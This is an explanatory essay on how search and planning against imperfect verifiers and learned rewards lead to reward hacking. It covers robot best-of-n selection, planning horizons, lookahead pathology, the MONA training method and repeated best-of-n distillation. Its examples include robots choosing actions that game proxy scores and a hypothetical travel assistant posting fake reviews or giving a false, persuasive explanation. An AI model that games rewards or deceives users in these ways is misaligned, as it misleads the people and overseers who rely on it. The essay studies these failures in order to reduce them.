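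Step-by-step search can fail even with a perfect verifier, because the verifier may be predicting the wrong thing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case where beam search does badly even though its value function contains no errors. A simpler version of the problem has two opening steps. After opening A, the chance of success is 50% whatever the model writes next. After opening B, 30% of continuations are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. A flawless OVM scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.3, so a beam of one chooses A and succeeds half the time. If the search had chosen B and then compared four continuations, it would have succeeded 76% of the time. A beam of two would have kept both openings and found the better one, so the narrow cap causes the failure here.

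## What happens when search chooses a robot's actions?

A robot that searches for its next movement selects step by step, like a tree search, but it can't go back and try another branch once its arm has moved. Many recent robots run a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of motor commands called a chunk. With best-of-n, the model samples N chunks, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. It then repeats the process from the resulting state.

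### A simulator with controlled errors

Khattar and colleagues ran the most controlled test of this method in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their verifier was a physics simulator, so they could make it exact or faulty. They used 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must handle household objects without gripping them wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands. The arm attempted each case ten times for each combination of verifier and N (1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75).

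The verifier simulated the next five control steps for each candidate. It gave a safety score from −1 to 0 and a progress score from −1 to 1, and the proxy reward was their average. One faulty verifier misplaced objects by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors affected only the scoring, not the environment in which the arm then moved. The table shows the results for all 60 cases.

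| Verifier | N | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Objects misplaced | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Average of the three faulty verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty verifier was slightly better than not choosing. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the exact verifier's improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Each single-verifier row covers 600 attempts, so chance can shift a completion rate by about two percentage points.

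Errors in object position made selection nearly useless, probably because they were as large as the full range of the progress score. That score gives full credit for bringing the gripper 8 cm closer to an object or the object 10 cm closer to its goal, so a 10 cm error is larger than most real differences between candidates. As in the winner's curse, independent noise of this kind can remove the benefit of selection but doesn't make selection harmful.

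### Where more candidates made things worse

In some groups of tasks, the gains did reverse.

| Tasks and verifier error | Change in N | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a violation | Attempts at each N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, hardest level, arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level, arm too strong | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% | 50 |
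| Handing over a soda can, objects misplaced | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% | 10 |

Khattar and colleagues say they picked these groups after seeing the results, because the groups show the effect. With so many combinations of task, error and N, some curves would fall by chance. In the soda-can task, successes fell from five in ten attempts to one in ten, and the 90% confidence intervals, about 27% to 73% and 2% to 35%, overlap.

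The human-safety result held up better than the obstacle-avoidance pattern, which weakened with more attempts. With 18 attempts per case, safe completion fell from 77% to 64% and violations rose from 13% to 20%, while the exact verifier stayed above 80% safe completion. But the fall in safe completion is only about 1.9 standard errors, and this group was chosen because it showed a fall.

It is also unclear whether these two groups show overoptimization, which requires the proxy reward to rise. In both, the average proxy reward of the chosen actions was lower with 75 candidates than with 30. However, the averages come from the situations the arm reached with each number of candidates, and an arm that has already made a mistake may have worse options left.

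The gap between proxy and true reward is clearer in a task of placing a frying pan. As N rose from 5 to 75 with misplaced objects, the proxy reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward under the exact simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. But the arm almost never completed this task at any N, so more search could not lower its success rate much. With the exact verifier, its success rate reached 100%.

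### Missed unsafe choices

The paper distinguishes two reasons a robot might choose an unsafe action. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts a violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts no violation, but the action causes one. The following scores are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted violations | Safety score | Progress score | Proxy reward | What would really happen |
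|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Touches a hand |
| B | None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Safe |
| C | One step in five | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | Touches a hand |

Best-of-3 picks C, an accepted unsafe choice. A developer could avoid this by rejecting every candidate with a predicted violation and choosing the remaining one with the most progress. Khattar and colleagues call this safety-first selection. It rejects C but picks A, a missed unsafe choice. Without C, the filter would have changed nothing, because A and B have the same safety score and both rules rank them by progress.

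Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous but looks safe and scores well. Khattar and colleagues applied safety-first selection to saved candidates from 400 attempts with misplaced objects. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates per decision to 161 with 75. With the ordinary rule, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

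Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may come from which decisions were counted. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the filter chose nothing and the count left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe, so the count included those 268 decisions. They probably came from dangerous situations, where misses are more likely. The counts for the two arm errors don't have this problem, since the number of decisions hardly varied with N.

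A filter that uses only predicted violations can't remove these choices, because the verifier predicts the same violations for the dangerous candidate and the safe one. The paper concludes that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can remove them, but a filter with a wider margin, which also rejected predicted near misses, might catch some. It would also reject safe actions. Reliably telling A from B takes information the verifier lacks, such as readings from a second camera or a contact sensor.

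### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues also tested two remedies with N fixed at 75. The first, soft best-of-n, picks at random but favours high scores. At its best setting for each error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong one. Violations fell by two or three points with both. With misplaced objects, safe completion rose by only 1.3 points.

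Each of these gains is about 1.5 standard errors or less, and the best of several settings will look better than it is. A faulty verifier with soft selection also did better than the exact verifier with ordinary best-of-n, which completed 49.8% safely. Chance may explain this, but even an exact five-step simulation is only a proxy for finishing the task.

The second remedy adjusted the weights on safety and progress for each kind of error. In the human-safety group, with the strong arm and 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 70% to 86%. Across the 57 cases not used for fitting, it raised safe completion only from 52.3%, the rate for soft selection with the original weights, to 53.9%. For the weak arm, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%.

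With misplaced objects, the fitted weight on safety was zero, evidently because predicted violations carried so little information, and the violation rate rose slightly. Fitting also requires the exact simulator's scores for the saved candidates, and a developer who had those scores in normal use would not need the faulty verifier.

### Planning against learned preferences

The errors in that simulator were artificial. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that plan using a reward model trained on choices between pairs of short clips. Some of the choices came from people and some from a simulated teacher.

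The base policy, trained to imitate recorded behaviour, plans the next 20 steps. The planner makes 256 variations of this plan by adding random noise, and the reward model scores each one. The robot carries out the first action of a weighted average of the variations, with weights proportional to e^{score/λ}, and then plans again. A smaller λ makes the search favour high-scoring variations more strongly. The table shows average true reward.

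| Task and source of preferences | Base policy, no search | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, 300 human choices | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated choices | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated choices | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Running (HalfCheetah), 2,000 human choices | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
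| Hopping (Hopper), 2,000 human choices | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

The worst result is a 76% loss, in the first row. The base policy opened the drawer every time, while hard search failed to open it in all 20 runs. On the hopping task, search hurt performance even with the true reward, because a 20-step plan is too short to include a later fall. On the window-opening task, hard search helped no matter how few choices the reward model had learned from.

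The reward model trained on 300 human choices was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, at 97%. Bakshi and Bose trace its failure to 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When they ordered every pair by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, it never did. A planner compares variations of a single plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

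Accuracy on held-out clips is a poor way to decide how hard a robot should search. One reward model was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true reward. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of those candidates by true reward and used the result to set the search strength. This was the safest method they tried, and it succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. However, it achieved only 86% to 94% of the base policy's reward without search, and its cautious search settings reduced reward on the window task.

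### When success and failure rise together

A developer who tracks only the success rate can miss the harm from optimizing a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle of three drawers, using Robometer, a model that scores camera footage, as the proxy reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy.

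Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Light selection towards a tilted distribution makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict correctly, for each of three block arrangements, whether a policy would stack the wrong block.

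They trained a policy instead of sampling from it, but the same reasoning applies to best-of-n. Best-of-2 multiplies an outcome's frequency by twice its average reward rank, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures each outscore other failures about 91% of the time. Choosing the better of two complete attempts would then raise success from 17% to about 27% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 22%. Any cap that allows more than one attempt has this problem, and the success rate doesn't peak, so the developer can't use it to spot the problem. In their experiments, training more gently only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

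Correcting the score worked better. Luo and colleagues put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places in the simulator, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then didn't raise the score. In the block arrangement where wrong stacks had risen from 20% to 69%, using the corrected score reduced them to zero.

### How low would the cap have to be?

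With some verifiers, any search lowers performance. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) used a learned critic to choose among action chunks from MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model. Best-of-4 selection cut the model's success rate from 75.0% to 4.3%, and choosing from 8 or 16 candidates did worse, even as the critic's score for the chosen chunk kept rising. The researchers checked that they hadn't reversed the ranking by mistake. The same critic slightly improved the robot's performance when they used it only to nudge each action.

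The collapse also shows that a cap on each decision does little to limit selection over a whole task. Under ordinary visual conditions, the model failed 2.8% of the time without selection and 91.8% of the time with best-of-4. Choosing among four complete attempts could have raised the failure rate to at most 11.2%, four times the original rate. But a robot that selects action chunks chooses many times per attempt, up to 40 in Khattar and colleagues' tests.

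Other verifiers work well with many more candidates. *RoboMonkey* (2025) compared two verifiers on the same 64 candidate actions, measuring how far the chosen action was from a recorded correct one. With a value function called V-GPS, the error grew beyond 8 candidates, while with RoboMonkey's own verifier it kept shrinking up to 64. The comparison did not measure whether the robot finished its task. More training data can also make a wider search useful. Bakshi and Bose found that with 500 training comparisons, best-of-16 did worse than a single noisy action on both tasks they tried, but with 2,000, selection helped at every number of candidates tested.

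If the verifier is good, a low cap reduces task completion only slightly but may allow more safety violations. In Khattar and colleagues' tests, the exact verifier had reached about 50% safe completion by N = 5, but violations kept falling as N grew.

A developer therefore has to choose N for each verifier by running the robot at several values and counting violations separately from successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 10% to 18%, she would need about 290 attempts at each value of N, nearly six times as many as Khattar and colleagues had when they first saw that rise.

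## Does planning fewer steps ahead help?

The robots in Bakshi and Bose's experiments planned 20 steps, took the first one, and planned again. This is *model-based planning*, in which the planner uses a model of the world to predict the state that each action leads to. It simulates many sequences of actions this way and compares their predicted rewards.

With a perfect model, the true reward and enough compute to plan to the end, planning fewer steps ahead doesn't help. But a robot usually has to learn its model from a limited number of trials, so the total reward the model predicts is a proxy for the total the robot will collect. A longer plan gives the prediction more chances to go wrong.

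### Why a shorter horizon can do better

Suppose the traveller's assistant can either book a reliable dinner worth 1 tonight or send her to one of ten bars. The bars serve nothing worth eating, but each holds a draw for a tasting menu tomorrow that is worth 6 more than her usual dinner. The true chance of winning is one in ten at every bar, so a visit is worth 0.6 on average. The assistant knows what the dinners are worth, but it has to estimate the odds from records of five past visits to each bar.

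An assistant that plans one day ahead books the dinner and gets 1. An assistant that plans two days ahead looks for a bar where at least one of the five visitors won, because a one-in-five chance of 6 is worth 1.2, more than the dinner's 1. Each bar has a 41% chance of having a winner among its five visitors by luck, and there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the ten bars does. The assistant therefore almost always sends her to a bar, and she gets 0.6 on average.

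The two-day assistant makes this mistake about 45% of the time with 50 recorded visits per bar, and almost never with 500. The short horizon is a disadvantage when the bars are good. If the true chance of winning were three in ten, a visit would be worth 1.8, but the one-day assistant would still book the dinner.

With a one-day horizon, booking the dinner is best whatever the odds, so errors in the estimated odds can't change the choice. With two days, any of eleven plans can look best, and the planner tends to choose the one whose odds are most overestimated. This is the winner's curse again, this time in choosing among plans rather than restaurants.

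Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2015, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) restates it. Their planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* below 1, so distant rewards count for less but there is no sharp cut-off. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 steps when γ is 0.9.

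Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that people judge the agent at an effective horizon of H₀, and that it plans with a shorter one, H. Written in terms of horizons, the theorem limits how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ (H₀ − H) + 2H² · √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. Π is the number of policies that are best under at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. It is 1 when the planner considers only the immediate reward, and it can grow to A^S, the total number of policies.

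The term H₀ − H is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. The other term is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan contains more predictions and a wrong prediction at one step can affect all the rewards after it. The table gives the limit for a world with ten states and two actions, with H₀ = 100, Π = 20 and δ = 0.01.

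| Tries of each action in each state | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 30 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 95 | 113 | 475 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 92 | 84 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 90 | 74 | 48 |

The best horizon moves from about 10 steps to about 30 and then to the full 100. If Π stays fixed, the best horizon grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data doubles it. The theorem is nearly useless as a guarantee, since the agent can never lose more than 100 and most of the limits in the table are close to or above that. It is more useful for explaining why there should be a best horizon.

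### Curves from experiments

The effect appears with far less data than the theorem suggests. Arumugam and colleagues generated random worlds of the size used in the table, in which each action could lead to any of five states. An agent collected between 5 and 50 runs of ten random actions, estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from them, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The researchers then measured how much reward the agent lost in the true world, using a discount factor of 0.99. The loss was smallest when the agent planned with an intermediate discount factor, and the best discount factor rose as the agent had more data. Jiang and colleagues had already found the same pattern.

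The planning horizon works well as a setting only if adjusting it changes the number of competing policies gradually. The change was gradual in these worlds. Arumugam and colleagues estimated that this number, Π, rose smoothly from 1 to about 20 of the 1,024 possible policies as the discount factor approached 0.99.

They also proved that a short horizon is just one way to get this benefit. For any restricted set of policies, the loss is at most the reward given up by excluding better policies, plus twice the model's largest error about any policy in the set. A larger set gives up less reward but leaves more room for a large error. They tested two other restrictions. One made the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which gave almost a mirror image of the discount curves. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this effectively shortens the horizon, because random actions make the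 distant future harder to predict.

The other restriction was on the size of the policy network. They trained a model of Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, on 40,000 recorded episodes, and then trained policy networks of different sizes inside the model. Larger networks scored better in the model, but in the real game, scores fell once the network had more than about 250 hidden units. This is the same kind of overoptimization seen with reward models, except that the proxy is the learned model's predictions.

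Modern planners show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) trained a model for each of four control tasks, froze it, and changed only the planning horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual 6, and planning took three to five times as long. *HaM-World* attributes the trade-off to prediction errors that compound over the plan. Some of the drop may have another cause. The planner samples a fixed number of action sequences, which cover the possible 20-step plans much more thinly than the possible 6-step ones, so it can miss good plans even when the model is accurate.

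### Lengthening the horizon as the model improves

If the best horizon depends on the model's accuracy, a developer who sets a cap once will find that it becomes too short as the agent learns. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied an agent that meets a series of related tasks and uses what it learned in the earlier ones. For each new task, it blends the average of its earlier models with the estimate from the new task's own data. The weight on the earlier models is:

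1 / (σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1)

Here t is the number of the current task, m is the number of samples of each action in each state, and σ measures how much the tasks differ. With σ = 0.1 and many earlier tasks, the weight is 95% when m is 5 and 17% when m is 500. The agent therefore relies mostly on past tasks until it has enough data about the current one.

In a ten-state world, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the agent the correct average model and increased the weight on it. The loss fell and the best horizon lengthened, much as they would with more data. They also proved that the average loss shrinks as the agent meets more tasks, and used this theorem to derive rules for raising the discount factor slowly.

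### Errors in the reward

In the theorems so far, the agent knows the true reward and has to learn only the *dynamics*, meaning what each action leads to. The advice to lengthen the horizon as the agent's model of the dynamics improves doesn't carry over to learned rewards, because when the reward is wrong, better predictions can make a long horizon more dangerous. For example, the fake-review plan depends on the assistant predicting that its reviews will raise the café's rating. An assistant with an accurate model of the review site would find the plan, while one with a poor model might never find it.

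Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, come close to isolating reward errors because their planner used the exact simulator, so its dynamics were right. They trained simulated walking and running robots to imitate four expert demonstrations. Their method trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, derives a reward from that network, and trains a policy to maximize the reward. Developers normally discard the learned reward after training, but Qi and colleagues kept it for planning.

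At each step, the imitation policy proposes several first actions. The planner simulates H steps after each one, following the imitation policy, and scores it as:

(sum of learned rewards over H steps, discounted) + γᴴ · V(final state)

V is a *value estimate*, a network trained to predict the total reward from a state onwards. With H = 0, the planner relies on V alone. As H grows, it relies more on the learned reward.

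Qi and colleagues tried horizons of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps with ten candidate actions, and neither extreme was best. They concluded that both the learned reward and the value estimate were imperfect. The number of candidates was the same at every horizon, so having more plans to choose from can't explain the drop at 100. If the value estimate had been accurate for the learned reward, the horizon would hardly have mattered, since simulating the imitation policy and adding up its rewards should give the same total as predicting it.

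Planning still improved results. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it raised the average score from 4,059 to 5,240, compared with 9,892 for the expert. But planning with the learned reward from random actions, instead of from the imitation policy, gave a score of −284. The learned reward was good enough to choose among the imitation policy's proposals, but not to find good behaviour without them.

### Lookahead pathology

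Looking further ahead can also hurt in games where the program knows the rules and the goal exactly. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied *minimax* search, which assumes that each player will choose their best move. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and works backwards to choose a move. In some artificial games, deeper search led to worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*.

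A small game shows how it happens. Each player always has two moves. When a player is winning, exactly one of the moves keeps the win, and when a player is losing, neither leads to a winning position. The program judges any position correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. If both moves look equally good, it picks one at random.

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
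|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

When the program looks two moves ahead, it evaluates the opponent's replies. After the right move, both replies lose for the opponent. If the program misjudges either of them, it predicts that the opponent will play that one, so the right move looks like a mistake. This happens 19% of the time, compared with 10% when the program evaluates the position directly. After the wrong move, the error rate falls only from 10% to 9%, which doesn't make up the difference. At every level, minimax picks the most favourable estimate for whoever is moving, and favourable estimates are more likely to be errors.

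Chess programs improved greatly by searching deeper, so real games must differ from this one. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes a 2010 explanation by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, the evaluation has only a few possible values, and nearby positions have unrelated outcomes. In most real games, nearby positions are alike. A chess player who is a queen ahead usually still is after any sensible move, so one wrong estimate is less likely to change the search's result. Nau and colleagues found pathology in some parts of chess, including some endings, and in variations of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

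Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search, which averages scores instead of assuming best play. They generated artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that each alternative to a winning player's correct move loses. The small game above has a critical rate of 1. For each setting, they created 500 games and ran the search for 10 to 100,000 rounds.

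With a critical rate of 1, more rounds eventually led to worse choices at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mostly when players had many moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. In real chess, a strong engine's estimates put the critical rate above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of sampled positions. Later in the game, most positions were either very unforgiving or very forgiving, so some parts of a chess game might be vulnerable.

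For games with a critical rate of 1, Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the search can go wrong even when it evaluates every position perfectly. Their proof requires a very large bonus for rarely tried moves, which makes the search explore all branches about equally. In the two-move game, the positions just below the right move are all won and those just below the wrong move are all lost, a gap of 100 percentage points. One level down the gap is 50 points, then 25, and after seven levels it is below 1. A search that averages over thousands of deep positions can barely distinguish the moves, and chance differences in which branches it has extended can outweigh the real difference between them. The standard version of the algorithm finds the best move given unlimited rounds, but that can take extremely long.

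A depth cap would help here, but the fault is that the search averages its scores. Minimax, which doesn't average, never gets worse with depth if its judgements are perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise developers to plot decision quality against search effort in their own application before deploying a search that averages.

### What happens at the cut-off

A planner that looks only five steps ahead still needs some way to account for later rewards. If it ignores them, it will not avoid harm that comes after the fifth step, as with the falls of Bakshi and Bose's hopping robot.

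*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) found the same weakness in a hopping robot whose target speed changed without warning. A planner with a fixed horizon matched the new speeds closely by exploiting the near future, but it kept falling over. Its average reward per step was −0.30, even though it had an exact model of the current dynamics.

Planners usually account for rewards beyond the cut-off by adding a value estimate there, as Qi and colleagues did. If that estimate is wrong by at most ε, it adds at most γᴴ · ε to the error in a plan's score, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps planned. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 95% of ε for a five-step plan, 61% for a 50-step plan, and 37% for a 100-step plan. A tight cap on depth therefore makes the choice of plan depend almost entirely on the value estimate,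 which is itself a proxy.

*Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023) analyzes planning when the dynamics and rewards are exact but the value at the cut-off is poor, because it assumes the agent will return to an old, bad policy. A longer horizon always raises the score the planner assigns to its best plan, but it doesn't always improve the agent's real performance, since the planner may choose a path that looks good only because of how the old policy would have continued. Performance does approach the best possible as the horizon H grows, because the shortfall is at most γᴴ · r_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this limit is 95 out of a possible 100 for a five-step plan and 0.7 for a 500-step one.

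Lu and colleagues' own method adjusts the horizon as it runs. The agent plans to its full horizon when several independent value networks disagree, or when their estimates don't match the outcome of the plan. Otherwise it plans less to save computation. In the changing-speed task it averaged 0.48 per step. Jiang and colleagues advise planning less when uncertain, but they mean uncertainty about the dynamics model, while this rule responds to uncertainty about the value estimate. A developer should therefore shorten the horizon when the dynamics model is unreliable and lengthen it when the value estimate is. If both are unreliable, neither rule gives much guidance.

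Longer planning can also reduce the need for safety interventions. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with a *shield*, a program that checks each proposed action before the robot takes it. The shield simulates an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking, from the state the action would lead to, and blocks the action if the robot could no longer reach safety. Ordinary shields then make the robot brake, which often leaves it stuck. Banerjee and colleagues instead had a planner search for a safe action that also made progress, judged by the expected rewards over a few steps and a value estimate after that.

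In the study's hardest task, a robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls, planning one, five or nine steps ahead. The one-step planner needed far more interventions than the five-step planner and earned much less reward. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one, but both ended up at the same level. Search effort grew roughly exponentially with the planning horizon, so the extra four steps required a lot of search for what they added.

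Each intervention was an unsafe action that the shield blocked, not an accident. The shield can do this at any horizon if its model is exact and the world has no randomness, as in these tests. More interventions mean that the robot's own policy kept proposing actions from which it couldn't recover. The study also shows that planning can fail when the value estimate is bad. Early in training, before the estimate was good, the five-step planner got some robots through the first wall, but one spent a long time trying to cross the second, then retreated and got stuck.

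### Limiting the horizon in training

A developer can also limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, which is different from limiting how far it searches when it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, including rewards many steps later. An agent can therefore learn to take a step that is useless in itself but sets up an exploit. *MONA* removes that credit. Training judges each action by:

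rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn to save money for Saturday, but only if the overseer recognizes that saving is a good idea. The table uses invented scores to apply this to the traveller's assistant on Monday.

| Monday's action | Monday's reward | Proxy reward for the rest of the week | Overseer's approval | Total with ordinary training | Immediate reward only | MONA |
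|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dinner | 4 | 22 | 0 | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheap noodles, to save for Saturday | 3 | 24 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake reviews for the bad café | 2 | 28 | −1 | 30 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the fake reviews. Training on the immediate reward alone favours the ordinary dinner and gives up the benefit of planning, while *MONA* favours the noodles.

The table also shows why a shallow search at run time doesn't give the same protection. An assistant that looks only one step ahead and ignores everything later will never post fake reviews. But most shallow planners add a value estimate at the cut-off. If the developer trained that estimate on the ratings of whole weeks, it will have learned that a café with flattering reviews leads to a week of five-star scores. The one-step assistant then scores the fake reviews at 2 + 28 = 30 and chooses them, without simulating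 any dinners after Monday. A cap on search depth can't remove this long-term incentive because it comes from the value estimate.

The overseer's approval is also a judgement about the future, so it serves the same purpose as a value estimate. But a learned value estimate rises whenever an exploit has earned reward in training, even if nobody understands why, whereas the overseer approves a step because it seems useful to her. An agent that carries out an opaque scheme gets no extra approval for it and is probably somewhat worse off, so training gives it no reason to learn one. This holds only while she judges the step itself. If she waited for the results and approved whatever had led to high ratings, the long-term incentive would return.

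An agent trained this way may still plan many steps ahead when it acts. *MONA* limits only the planning that optimization causes, and a language model may already have learned to plan from its training text. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that earn reward within a single step, such as a persuasive but false explanation of why the traveller should eat at the café. *MONA* presents this as an acceptable tradeoff, on the view that single-step reward hacking is easier to address than multi-step reward hacking. The overseer also limits how good the agent's long-term plans can be, because an excellent first step earns no approval if she doesn't recognize it as useful.

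## What does a cap fail to limit?

*MONA* changes the training reward, because limiting search at run time can't remove a habit that a model learned in training. Similarly, capping breadth at four candidates limits how far each selected answer departs from the base policy, but not the selection that shaped that policy or the search a model does while writing a single answer.

### Training on the winners

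Suppose a developer runs best-of-4 on many prompts, trains the model to answer the way the winners did, and then runs best-of-4 on the new model. Each new candidate is as good as the best of four old answers, so the best of four new candidates is as good as the best of 16 old ones. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *BOND*. Best-of-n repeated k times against the same reward, with perfect training in between, is:

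best-of-nᵏ

Setting n = 4 and k = 5 gives best-of-1,024. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in 10,000 from the original model is an exploit and that exploits always score highest.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent draws from the original model | KL divergence from the original model (nats) | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
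| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.64% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 9.7% |

Each round moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous version, but after five rounds it is 5.9 nats from the original. That is more than the sum of the five steps, 3.2 nats, because KL divergence isn't additive. A developer who measures each model only against its predecessor will therefore underestimate the total.

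Repeating best-of-n also removes the limit that sampling compute normally puts on it. On Gao and colleagues' curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, selected answers become worse than unselected ones only after about 24 million draws, far more than anyone would make for one prompt. But thirteen rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to 67 million draws and need only 52 answers per prompt. Both figures are far beyond the 60,000 draws on which Gao and colleagues tested the curve, so the exact crossing point means little.

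### Deliberate distillation

Training a model to reproduce the results of a more expensive procedure is called distillation. Two methods distil best-of-n on purpose, so that a single answer is about as good as the winner of n. Both rely on the fact that, ignoring ties, best-of-n is exactly the policy that maximizes:

E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π₀) / (n − 1)

Here u is again an answer's rank under the base policy. This is the usual training objective with a KL penalty, except that the reward is log u and the KL coefficient is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.33 for best-of-4 and about 0.001 for best-of-1,024.

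In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to match the best-of-n distribution. They tested the method on a small model that wrote film reviews, with a classifier rewarding positive ones. Best-of-n itself gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Among the trained models, theirs supplied half of the points on the frontier of that trade-off, more than any of the three other methods they plotted.

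BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains a model to imitate the winning answers and also reinforces the model's own answers according to their rank. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimization, which is one reason they give for keeping n small and repeating the process. Their method compares the model with an "anchor", a recent copy of itself that is periodically updated.

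On a summarization task, Sessa and colleagues found that the reward levelled off early when they distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 once, but kept rising when they repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4 distillation. They present this as an advantage, since nobody has to choose n in advance. It is a drawback for anyone who wants n to be a safety limit, because the amount of selection depends on when training stops. A small n reduces the compute needed for sampling and makes training steadier, but repeated selection approaches the same large n that they warn about. Their final models did give better answers in side-by-side comparisons, so they may not have reached that point.

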